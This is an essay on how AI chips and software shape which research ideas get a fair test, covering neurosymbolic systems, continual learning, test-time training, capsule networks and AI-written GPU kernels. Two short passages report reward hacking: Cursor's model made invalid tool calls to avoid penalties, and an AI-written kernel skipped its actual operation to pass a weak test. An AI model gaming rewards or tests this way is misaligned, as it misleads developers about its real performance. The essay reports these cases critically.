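The best reply to the hardware objection is that symbolic work can stay on CPUs, as it already does when language models call Python interpreters, solvers or proof checkers. This works well in AlphaGeometry because a language model shortens the search by suggesting a point or line to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program that needs no matrix multiplication works out the exact steps that follow.

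Agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to carry out a task, now run a lot of work on CPUs. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured five agents on two machines. A programming agent spent 25% to 38% of its time running code on the machine with the slower GPU, and up to 65% on the one with the faster GPU. A chemistry agent spent 85% to 88% of its time calculating the shapes of large molecules. Not all such work is reasoning, since another agent spent more than 80% of its time searching a large collection of documents.

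A better CPU doesn't necessarily help a single agent much. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 recorded tasks on a desktop processor. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the CPU's share of a typical task only 15% faster, and going from one core to four made it at most 5% faster. Running many agents at once is an easier way to improve performance, because the GPU can serve some while others wait for their tools. Raj and colleagues cut the typical waiting time by a factor of up to 1.7 by overlapping CPU and GPU work like this. Adiletta and colleagues also describe SwarmX, a scheduling system that its developers tested on nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, or almost 1,000 cores per GPU.

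Demand for CPUs has risen accordingly. In July 2026, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the shortage of AI hardware had spread to server processors and that suppliers were pushing Chinese internet companies into long-term commitments. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, said the same month that agents rely more heavily on CPUs (Constantin, 2026, *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*). AMD has a commercial interest in this claim, but Intel's results support it. In October, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reported that Intel's data-centre revenue had grown at its fastest rate in 15 years and that the company still couldn't meet demand. Martin names agents as one major cause of that demand.

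Data-centre operators are therefore already buying large numbers of the chips that run symbolic programs best. A new method that needed many more would face a shortage, but nobody would have to design a new chip, because several companies already make these in volume.

### When the two parts are hard to separate

Dividing work between a CPU and a GPU slows the computation when they have to exchange data very often. According to *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a common link between them carries about 32 billion bytes per second, while a GPU's own memory supplies 1 to 3 trillion. Sending a table of 10 million facts across the link takes about 5 milliseconds. If a solver then works on the table for a second, the transfer adds 0.5% to the total time. If a model needs a new table for every word it generates, and each word takes 10 milliseconds, the transfer adds 50%.

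Ctrl-G has this kind of close connection, because it uses a probabilistic model to steer each word towards text that meets the user's conditions. Wan and colleagues report that it took more than five minutes per task on a desktop GPU. Across the systems they studied, they put the overhead of moving data between CPU and GPU at more than 15%. *CogSys* (2025) found that moving symbolic data took half of the total time in its tests, with more than 80% of that spent on transfers from the CPU side to the GPU.

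Training the two parts together can cause the same problem. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must determine whether dashed lines in a picture connect two dots. A neural network estimates which neighbouring squares are connected, and a short logic program works out whether a path joins the dots. The training data give only a "yes" or "no" for each picture, so to correct the network, the system has to trace each answer back through the logic to the estimates that produced it, throughout training.

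In this example, the combined system was right 87% of the time, compared with 71% for a neural network alone. On a harder version, the combined system scored 89% and the network alone scored 50%, which is no better than guessing. However, the logic program included a rule about paths that a person had written.

Running the logic on a CPU slowed training modestly. Training took 41 hours that way and 32 hours after Biberstein and colleagues moved the logic to the GPU. Over eight applications, their system was on average 5.3 times faster than the CPU-based one, and existing programs could use it without changes. Dubrovin and colleagues had more mixed results with a similar system. It counted triangles in a large network 5.5 times as fast as a leading CPU program, but was slightly slower on a small network and slower at exact probabilistic reasoning. *DPNL* (2026) mentions a compromise called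 Dolphin, which keeps the logic on the CPU and does the probability and gradient calculations on the GPU.

Laboratories can also avoid joint training by letting a model call a solver and rewarding it for correct final answers. Training doesn't need gradients through the solver, so the solver can stay on a CPU. A reward for the final answer gives less information about which step went wrong, so the model may need many more attempts to learn. But those attempts mostly involve running a language model, which accelerators already do well.

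## Learning continuously after deployment

Almost all of a model's training ends before anyone uses it. Its weights then stay fixed, so a chatbot doesn't learn from the questions it answers. Continual learning would let a model learn during use, without separate retraining, and some prominent critics of LLMs consider it the main thing these models lack. Today's chips look like an obstacle to continual learning because providers keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights.

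### Whether this is the missing ingredient

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. When he tried using LLMs to edit transcripts and pick out clips, he found that they didn't improve with practice and feedback as a person would. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) notes that laboratories spend heavily on teaching models to use web browsers and Excel. It argues that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which would make that training pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. On his Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicts gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps 5 to 10 years away.

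Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", said in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that LLMs learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal by which to judge an answer. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace LLMs. Patel asked why such learning couldn't start from an LLM, since laboratories had already used rewards to train LLMs to solve olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

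Others doubt that the gap is so deep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that models lack continual learning for practical and economic reasons. But another replied that a model has to learn continually from the start, and that one trained to imitate can't become a continual learner later.

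Models can also learn without changing their weights, by using their context, the text they are processing. GPT-6 Astra did this when it wrote itself descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 environments. This is learning after deployment, but it lasted for one session. Patel's complaint is about skills that build up over months, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

### What separate weights cost

Batching works only when users share the same weights. If each user's copy of the model has learned something different, the chip has to read a full set of weights for each user every time it generates a token for them.

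Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, and serves 64 users. With Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 70 GB | 4,480 GB |
| Weights to read per step | 70 GB | 4,480 GB |
| Time to read them | 3.6 ms | 233 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 274 | 4.3 |

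Separate weights need an extra 4,410 GB of memory. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so the provider would need at least 16 GPUs instead of one. The 16 GPUs could read their portions of the weights at the same time and finish a step in about 15 milliseconds, but each token would still take 64 times as much chip time. If chip time were the only cost, a $20 subscription would rise to $1,280.

This penalty affects any chip that keeps weights in a separate memory, not just chips built for matrix multiplication, because the chip has to read each user's weights for each token. A chip designed for per-user weights would therefore mainly need more memory and bandwidth. AI chip makers already have reason to supply both, because ordinary LLMs need them too.

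Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that learns continually on 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Javed said that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with current memory. He thinks the goal could be within reach in five to ten years. Sutton supports this with a calculation that assumes efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years.

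AGI may not need separate weights for each user. A laboratory could let one model learn from everything its copies do and then give all of them the same updated weights. Users might prefer a model that learns only from them, but a lack of such models would not stop a laboratory from building a system that can do most intellectual work.

### Learning from one example at a time

Learning takes more memory than answering because Adam, the usual rule for updating weights, keeps two running averages for each weight, typically in four bytes each. For the 70-billion-parameter model, these averages add 560 GB for each copy that learns separately.

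To update all the weights after a single token, the chip would read them once to make a prediction and again to work out the changes, then write them back, moving 210 GB in all. It would also move 1,120 GB to read and write the averages. At Rubin's bandwidth this takes 69 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so the matrix units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

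But text rarely has to arrive one token at a time. A document of 1,000 tokens gives each weight table 1,000 inputs at once, so the arithmetic takes about 105 milliseconds while the memory traffic stays the same. So an LLM that learned from one document at a time could use the chip fairly well. The problem is worse for a robot that has to learn from each moment as it happens.

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that updating all of a model's weights once on a long text takes as much arithmetic as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the text contains, or 120,000 tokens for a text of 100,000. The paper calls this untenable, and its method updates only a small part of the attention step. That much computation is hard to justify for help with a single question, but it seems reasonable for a lesson that a model would keep and use for months.

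Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, offers a way to test whether chips are holding back continuous learning. Early methods used each experience once, as it arrived. Modern ones store experiences in a buffer and learn from batches of them, which suits GPUs. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) removed the buffer from three leading methods and tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. The methods did little better than random behaviour, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Two older methods designed for streams of experience also failed when they used deep networks.

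Elsayed and colleagues fixed this by changing the algorithm. Their recipe, Stream-X, rescales the inputs and rewards, keeps the signals inside the network in a steady range, and limits the size of each update. If the latest experience calls for a change u in some weight, the program keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent |u|, and changes the weight by

α u / v

v is never smaller than |u|, so no weight can move by more than α, however surprising the experience. With these additions, streaming methods often matched batch methods. One learned to play Pong from screen pixels on a microcontroller, a chip with very little memory and computing power.

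So streaming learning didn't have to wait for better chips, at least for networks of this size. Chips may still have delayed it indirectly. Researchers reported the instability in 2015, and Elsayed and colleagues write that the field then mostly avoided the problem by using batches, which are easy to run in parallel. Their solution came about nine years after the 2015 report, so this is a plausible case of recognition delay. It is less clear how much was lost, because the experiments don't show whether the recipe works for networks with billions of weights.

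### Test-time training

Test-time training puts a small network inside a larger model and trains it while the model reads. Researchers call the small network's weights fast weights, and the rest of the model stays fixed. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. The model then does two things:

W ← W − η ∇L(f(k), v)

o = f(q)

The first line changes the fast weights W so that the small network f gives an output closer to v for input k. L measures the error, ∇L is the direction that increases it fastest, and η sets the step size. The second line uses the updated network to look something up. The fast weights act as a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer's record of earlier tokens grows with the text.

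Updating after every token forces the chip to work in sequence, as in a recurrent network. Early designs therefore updated every 16 to 64 tokens, but Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, report that these often used less than 5% of a GPU's peak arithmetic rate. For an h by h table and a chunk of b tokens, they give the arithmetic intensity as

b / (1 + 2b/h)

With h = 1,024, a chunk of 16 tokens gives 15.5 operations per byte, far below the 290 or so that an H100 needs to run at full speed. A chunk of 2,048 tokens gives about 410. Zhang and colleagues used chunks of 2,048 to a million tokens and reached up to 70% of an A100's peak speed with a few dozen lines of ordinary PyTorch code.

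The drawback of large chunks is that the update treats the tokens in a chunk as an unordered set, and in a language model nothing in a chunk can affect the fast weights until the next chunk begins. Zhang and colleagues added attention over nearby tokens to compensate. On text, their simplest version still did worse than a method that updated after every token and had a memory of the same size. Their method did better only with a nonlinear memory six times as large and a more elaborate update rule. In drawing a scene from new angles, where the input is a set of images with no natural order, large chunks did better even with equal memory.

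In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that continues its ordinary training, predicting the next token, on the text it is reading. Its predictions were clearly worse when it updated less often than about every 1,000 tokens. More frequent updates used the chip so inefficiently, and were so unstable, that the researchers found it difficult to experiment with them. The hardware therefore limited what they could try, though a better chip would have fixed the inefficiency but not the instability.

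On texts of 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-parameter model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was far worse at remembering details. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the transformer.

Titans, a design from Google that also trains a memory network as it reads, shows how large the speed penalty can be and how much of it software can remove. Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025), in *TNT*, measured how long models with 150 million parameters took to reach the same prediction error on TPUs:

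| Model | Tokens per update | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | 8 | 19.5 |
| Titans | 128 | 3.7 |
| Fastest transformer | none | 1.0 |
| TNT | 64 | 1.1 |

TNT splits the memory into a global one, which updates every 2,048 tokens, and a local one, which updates much more often. The local memory returns to the same starting state at regular intervals, so the chip can process all the stretches between resets at once. A short final stage of training, which adds about 5% to the training compute, then adapts the model to smaller chunks. The best version had a perplexity of 23.1, which was better than the best Titans model's 25.1 but worse than the best transformer's 22.4. TNT removed almost all of a twentyfold slowdown without a new chip or even a custom kernel, but at that size there was still no reason to prefer it over a transformer.

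*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) presents a method that recovers some of what is lost when a model updates in large chunks. In a method that updates after every token, each token can have its own learning rate and its own influence on later updates. The paper derives a formula that gives exactly the same weights at the end of a chunk as applying those settings token by token, and it trains as fast as chunked methods. The formula works only if the chip calculates every token's correction from the weights at the start of the chunk, so the corrections still can't build on what the model learned from earlier tokens in the same chunk. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the method predicted text about as well as competing methods and was better at finding facts. It also found a passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those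 it had trained on.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also saves up its updates and applies them a chunk at a time. *Nested Learning* (2025), a successor to Titans, describes a whole model as a set of learning processes inside one another, and its Hope model has several levels of memory that update at different rates. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts this idea to images, also updates in chunks, and limits step sizes in a way that provably keeps the updates stable.

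Most of these systems reset their fast weights for each new text, so they are more like an efficient form of context than an employee who improves from month to month. Progress on them therefore answers only part of Patel's question.

### Forms of learning that suit the chips

Developers can give each user a small addition to the shared weights instead of a full copy. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight table W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it. For an 8,192 by 8,192 table and thin tables 16 numbers wide, the thin tables hold 262,144 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many as W. If the 70-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of such tables, each user's adapter would take about 0.55 GB at two bytes per number. Each step for 64 users would then require reading 105 GB of weights, which takes 5.5 milliseconds, instead of the 4,480 GB needed for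 full copies, which takes 233.

The adapters still cause some difficulty because a chip can multiply all users' inputs by W together but can't include their different adapters in the same multiplication, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. Programmers solved much of this in 2023. Punica, described in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), has a kernel that gathers the right adapter for each request and processes the requests together. *S-LoRA* (2023) served thousands of adapters from one machine. *LoRA Land* (2024) put 25 specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A100, with thousands of users.

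A provider could already afford to customize a small share of a model's weights for each customer. But such small changes may not store enough of what the model learns. Sutton wants a model to keep forming new concepts after deployment, as it did in training, and that may require changing weights throughout the network.

Another approach adds a large table of memory slots to the model and changes only the few slots most relevant to the new material. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that this gave a better balance between learning new facts and keeping old ones than LoRA or retraining every weight. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added these slots to already-trained models, with similar success. Both mainly tested factual questions, for which looking up documents already works well, so they are weak evidence about learning a skill.

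Companies can also retrain the shared model very often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this with its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a controlled comparison, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

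Cursor's method runs well on ordinary accelerators because its signal is noisy and needs large batches anyway. It also has a problem unrelated to chips. At one point the model learned to make invalid tool requests when it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those cases instead of penalising them. Javed accepts that the method is continual learning but calls it inefficient for a user who wants to teach the model something specific, since that user's lesson competes with everyone else's.

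Notes and long contexts avoid weight changes, but they take up memory. Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB for each token of context, so 64 users with 100,000 tokens each need about 2,100 GB, nearly half as much as 64 separate sets of weights. Many newer models store less per token, and a model can replace a long history with a page of notes. Still, providers evidently accept storing a lot of separate data for each user when the product requires it.

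### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Learning something new can destroy what a model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the network has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It then learns to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

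The weights 3 and −1 would have given correct answers to both questions, and training on both examples together would have found them. This is why large, mixed batches prevent much of the forgetting that affects a learner with a single stream of experience. A faster chip would not prevent that forgetting, because the same training would only reach the same wrong weights sooner.

LLMs can also lose earlier abilities when they are trained on new material. When *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* retrained every weight on new facts, the model learned little and became much worse at reasoning tests such as school mathematics. Researchers who build fast-weight models try to prevent this. Tandon and colleagues keep a second, fixed layer beside each layer that learns, to protect earlier knowledge. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) keeps the fast weights close to a stable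 reference copy.

Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn after long training. Sutton attributes this to the network starting with varied, random weights and training slowly making the weights less varied. His group's remedy, continual backprop, trains the network as usual but keeps adding a few new units with random weights. He proposes to reduce forgetting by giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives.

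Neither remedy looks hard to run on an accelerator. A step size for each weight means storing one more number per weight, and Adam already stores two. Restarting a few units takes almost no arithmetic. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and Javed, when asked whether the obstacle was algorithms or infrastructure, called it "absolutely an algorithmic gap". They have a company to promote and haven't yet shown the cure at the scale of an LLM, but they don't blame hardware, even though doing so would give them an excuse for slow progress.

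Javed does expect adoption to be slow, for a different reason. The new algorithms learn how to learn while they learn everything else, so he thinks a laboratory would have to train a new model from scratch instead of converting an old one. He also expects the first such models to be worse than existing ones, and thinks large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. Alexander's claim that adoption would be quick depends on laboratories accepting worse models once LLMs stopped improving.

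## How existing software affects which ideas get a fair test

Many of the methods described so far, including TNT and probabilistic circuits, became much faster without a new chip, so early tests would have underestimated them. Poorly suited software is probably the most common cause of recognition delay, because researchers usually test a new idea with software that other people wrote for older ideas.

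### From an idea to a chip

Most AI researchers write Python code in a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX instead of programming the GPU directly. These frameworks offer many ready-made functions. PyTorch had 2,898 functions and classes when Mince and colleagues counted them. For a common operation, the framework calls a kernel from a library that the chip's maker has tuned. Nvidia's cuBLAS library handles matrix multiplication, and its cuDNN, released in 2014, handles the standard parts of image-recognition networks. Frameworks can also use a compiler, which generates kernels from the researcher's code and can fuse several operations into one kernel.

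If no library has a kernel for a new operation, a researcher can write one by hand. That takes an expert two to eight weeks for each type of chip, according to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025). It is usually easier to build the operation from functions that the framework already has, which gives correct answers but can be slow. Take the "squash" function from capsule networks:

squash(x) = |x| x / (1 + |x|²)

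Here x is a list of numbers and |x| is its length, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The function keeps the list's direction and shrinks its length to less than 1. For a list of eight numbers, a version built from standard functions needs at least four kernels:

1. Square each number (8 reads, 8 writes).
2. Add up the squares (8 reads, 1 write).
3. Turn the sum into a scale factor (1 read, 1 write).
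4. Multiply each number by the factor (9 reads, 8 writes).

These steps move 44 numbers to or from main memory. A fused kernel would move only 16, because it would read the eight inputs once, keep the intermediate results near the processor and write eight results. With so little arithmetic to do, memory traffic and launch times determine the speed, so the four-kernel version would take roughly three times as long, even on a chip that suits both versions equally well. University of Jena's *Tensor Processing Primitives* (2021) argues that custom operations built from separate kernels use the hardware poorly and slow down work on new algorithms.

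### Capsule networks

Capsule networks were Hooker's example of a design that runs very poorly on accelerators. A capsule outputs a vector instead of the single number that an ordinary unit outputs. The vector's length gives the strength of some visual feature, and its direction describes the feature. A routing procedure decides over several rounds how much of each capsule's output goes to each capsule in the next layer. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the best-known version in 2017.

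Barham and Isard (2019) drew on their own trouble with capsules in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* to argue that engineers kept getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks while gradually making new ideas harder to explore. A blog post with the same title (acolyer, 2019) summarises their experiments. In one, they used a compiler to generate a kernel for ordinary convolution, the main operation in image networks. After an hour's search, the result was still eight times slower than existing well-tuned kernels. A researcher testing a new operation has no such kernels for comparison and can't tell how much of the slowness comes from the idea itself.

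Compilers sometimes produced good kernels. One search took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that outperformed a hand-tuned one, but a whole network may need many kernels. In both PyTorch and TensorFlow, the fastest way to run capsules was to build them from operations the frameworks already supported, even though this copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed.

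Nair and Jiang, two Princeton students, found that much of capsule networks' slowness had a simpler cause. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, they started from the most popular PyTorch version of a capsule network and improved it step by step. The table gives the time per batch of 100 images.

| Version | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 ms | 92 ms |
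| Matrix multiplication reordered | 174 ms | 66 ms |
| Needless rearranging of data removed | 124 ms | 45 ms |
| Eight convolutions merged into one | 93 ms | 32 ms |
| Compiler-generated kernels added | no gain | 24 ms |

Changes to ordinary PyTorch code made training 2.2 times faster, without any new kernels. The compiler helped only with inference. Training also needs kernels that calculate the weight changes by working backwards, and the compiler either couldn't produce these or made them too slow. For one routing step, its kernel was five times faster than PyTorch in the forward direction, but eight times slower once the backward calculation was included. The students also found that part of the original program stored 16 copies of the same numbers, which they didn't have time to fix, and that some other popular versions gave wrong results.

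Capsule networks never became a standard tool. Leading image models kept using ordinary convolutional networks and later moved to transformers. There was little evidence that capsules were a good idea, so we can't conclude that bad software and unsuitable chips killed one. The 2017 network did very well at recognising handwritten digits, but Nair and Jiang point out that this task is so easy that a network with subtle programming errors would probably do well too. Capsules also got attention, since Hinton was one of the most famous people in the field and Google's own engineers worked on running them.

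Slow software may still have kept people from trying larger capsule networks on harder images, where an advantage might have appeared. But Hooker, Barham and Isard show only that capsule networks were hard to run. Blaming the hardware for the loss of a good idea would also require evidence that capsule networks beat ordinary networks after equal training and tuning.

### Moving software between chips

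A researcher whose idea runs badly on one chip could try another, but the software often doesn't work there. Mince and colleagues sampled about 65 functions, including the most popular ones, from each of three frameworks and ran the frameworks' own tests on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. The table shows how many functions failed at least some of their tests.

| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
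|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions failed about as often as rare ones. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. The worst was a sorting function, which slowed from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. These were small tests, so fixed overhead such as compile time may explain some of the largest gaps.

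The JAX results suggest that TPU hardware rarely caused the failures. Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 97% of its functions worked on them. In a later summary, Mince reports that the most common error was that nobody had implemented the function for that chip. A researcher who tried a new idea in PyTorch on a TPU in 2023 could easily have mistaken a missing implementation for a limit of the hardware.

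Those figures come from software released in 2022 and 2023. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison on GPUs alone, found a much smaller penalty. It rebuilt 47 AI models and compared each with the best production software for its type. For most types, the two were about equally fast. Models that use linear attention, a relative of linear recurrence, ran 1.45 times as fast in the new version, and recommendation models ran 1.51 times as fast. So production software ran these less-favoured designs at only about two-thirds of the speed they could reach. That difference could change the result of a close comparison between designs, but it would not cancel out a large advantage.

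### The self-reinforcing loop

*The Giant Hippocampus* describes how such penalties could grow over time. A design that runs efficiently on the available accelerators attracts more benchmarks, larger implementations, better tools and more investment. These make it cheaper to run, so more researchers choose it, while competing designs get none of this help. Eventually its dominance can look like a scientific finding, even though it is partly due to convenience. The paper's main example of a neglected alternative is the neuromorphic chip, whose parts stay idle until a signal reaches them. The paper acknowledges that these chips don't currently outperform GPUs on large modern models.

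Barham and Isard ran into a small circular problem when they wanted frameworks to let programmers refer to the dimensions of a table by name instead of by number. The feature was hard to try out because the underlying kernels expected the dimensions in a fixed order, and nobody had much reason to write more flexible kernels because no framework used them.

The simpler view is that methods based on matrix multiplication are better, and good software followed because people wanted to use them. Under either view, we would expect most researchers to work on transformers and transformers to have the best software, so the present state of the field doesn't show which view is right. For instance, Oliaro and colleagues found that 472 of the 499 designs in Transformers, a popular library of AI models, would run on their existing set of operations, and that only 5 needed a truly new one. This could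 be because software discouraged people from inventing new operations or because the standard ones were enough. The library is also not a neutral sample, since it is named after the transformer architecture.

A better test would compare methods after equal amounts of arithmetic instead of equal time. If a neglected method does better than transformers with equal arithmetic but worse with equal time, the chip or the software is holding it back. If it does worse on both, the method itself looks weaker, although even this comparison favours transformers because people have spent years finding good training settings for them.

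If the loop is strong, many neglected methods should turn out to be competitive once someone writes good kernels for them. The evidence so far is mixed. Nonlinear recurrent networks caught up with transformers at predicting text once researchers gave them larger states and better kernels, but they barely beat the best linear hybrid. Fast feedforward networks ran three times faster on a GPU but still did not become widely used.

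Excellent software doesn't guarantee that a design will keep its lead. Convolutional networks suited GPUs very well and had cuDNN from 2014, yet transformers took over much of their work. *The Giant Hippocampus* presents this as hardware convenience winning over good design, and points out that image transformers needed far more training data to compete. But convolutional networks also suited the hardware, and they had a head start in software. Among methods that suit accelerators, then, such a head start seems too weak to protect an incumbent. This example can't show how well it protects one against methods that suit accelerators badly.

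### AI systems that write kernels

The loop depends partly on the cost of expert programming, which AI is greatly reducing. Someone with a new idea usually has slow code that gives the right answers and wants a fast version of it. KernelBench tests how well AI models can write that fast version, using 250 problems. Each problem provides working PyTorch code, and the model has to write a kernel that produces the same output. The score is the PyTorch time divided by the kernel's time, so a score above 1 means the kernel is faster.

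*Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) reported early results in which AI-written kernels matched PyTorch at matrix multiplication and ran 4.8 times as fast at layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network. However, the comparison ran PyTorch in full 32-bit arithmetic but let the AI-written kernels use less precise numbers.

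On recent Nvidia GPUs, one line of code tells PyTorch to round 32-bit numbers slightly so that the tensor cores can multiply them, which is up to eight times faster. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned this setting on in *KernelBench-Verified*. They also reran each kernel with its inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, because the standard test uses only numbers between 0 and 1. One AI-written kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but because the standard test contained none, it returned the input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speed-up.

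With both corrections, the average score of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than ordinary PyTorch. The unfair baseline accounted for most of the drop on problems dominated by matrix multiplication, while cheating mattered more on simple operations. The baseline can't explain the 2025 result for layer normalisation, which doesn't multiply matrices. Still, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel for 96% to 99% of the problems, depending on their difficulty, and it had to write each one without running it, which no human expert would do.

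Agents that can run, time and revise their kernels do better. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which uses performance measurements from the chip, produced kernels that were on average 1.56 times as fast as those from PyTorch's compiler on KernelBench's 100 single operations. Oliaro and colleagues tested five agents against a harder baseline, the expert-written kernels in production software. Four of the agents produced kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the expert-written ones, depending on the agent and the type of task.

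Most of this gain disappeared in complete models. Only 22 of 110 attempts to put an agent's kernels into a working model succeeded without changes. Many kernels conflicted with the compiler or crashed on input sizes missing from the isolated tests. After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the best agent made models 1.25 times as fast on average. LLMs stayed within 6% of their original speed, while an object-detection model became up to 2.2 times as fast, a protein-folding model 1.7 times and a linear-attention model 1.5 times. Oliaro and colleagues explain that gains were largest where the new kernels took up most of the running time. Another possible reason is that experts had left less to improve in LLMs. If so, AI-written kernels would help neglected designs most.

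Meta already uses such a system in production. Its advertising models include more than 200 data-preparation operations, such as hashing and sorting values into ranges, that are very unlike matrix multiplication. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to run that step on separate CPU servers or postpone the model's launch. In one model, the extra servers raised the delay for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. *KernelEvolve* reports that Meta's AI system cut kernel development time from weeks to hours and sped up production tasks by up to 17 times over PyTorch. The 17-fold speedup is a best case reported by the company that built the tool, and the PyTorch versions may not have been well tuned.

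AI can also fill the kind of gap that Mince and colleagues found. In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) used freely available LLMs to write PyTorch functions for Meta's own AI chip. The models received each function's documentation and three examples, then revised their code in response to error messages. They produced working versions of 481 of the 568 functions, which together passed more than 20,000 tests. The project aimed for correctness rather than speed, but slow functions are enough for many first experiments.

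### Unfamiliar operations and chips

A missing ingredient might need an operation that isn't in any model's training data. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that success at writing kernels depends critically on having specialised examples to learn from. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the broadest relevant test, tried 21 combinations of models and agents on 210 operations drawn from standard PyTorch functions, cuBLAS, and vLLM, a program for running LLMs that has many specialised kernels. The most accurate agent overall was Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

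| Source | Median success rate | Claude Code's success rate | Median speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 63% | 92% | 0.83 |
| vLLM | 26% | 68% | 1.24 |
| cuBLAS | 36% | 94% | 0.53 |

Success was much rarer on the specialised operations, and four of the stronger combinations all failed on 13 of the 50. But when a kernel for one of these operations worked, it was usually faster than the original. The opposite was true of matrix routines from cuBLAS, where correct kernels reached only about half the speed of Nvidia's own code.

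The vLLM result probably makes AI look worse at new operations than it is. The models saw how a program calls each operation but not the code that carries it out, so they had to work out some of what the operation did, which an inventor could have told them. Each task also had a limit of 30 minutes, while the agents that Oliaro and colleagues tested typically spent 6 to 12 hours on an operation. Newer models have also come out since.

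The results of a May 2026 contest are more favourable. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-place entry in which AI agents wrote every line of the kernels for Gated DeltaNet, a fairly recent linear recurrent layer. However, there were already published Gated DeltaNet kernels to learn from. *CuBridge* (2026), which adapts expert-written attention kernels to new variants, lists its need for a good expert kernel as a limitation. AI therefore looks strong at writing kernels for operations that resemble known ones, but less reliable for unfamiliar operations. It also struggles when several GPUs have to work together. Together AI found that the best model solved less than a third of 87 such problems, although a few of its kernels beat anything publicly available.

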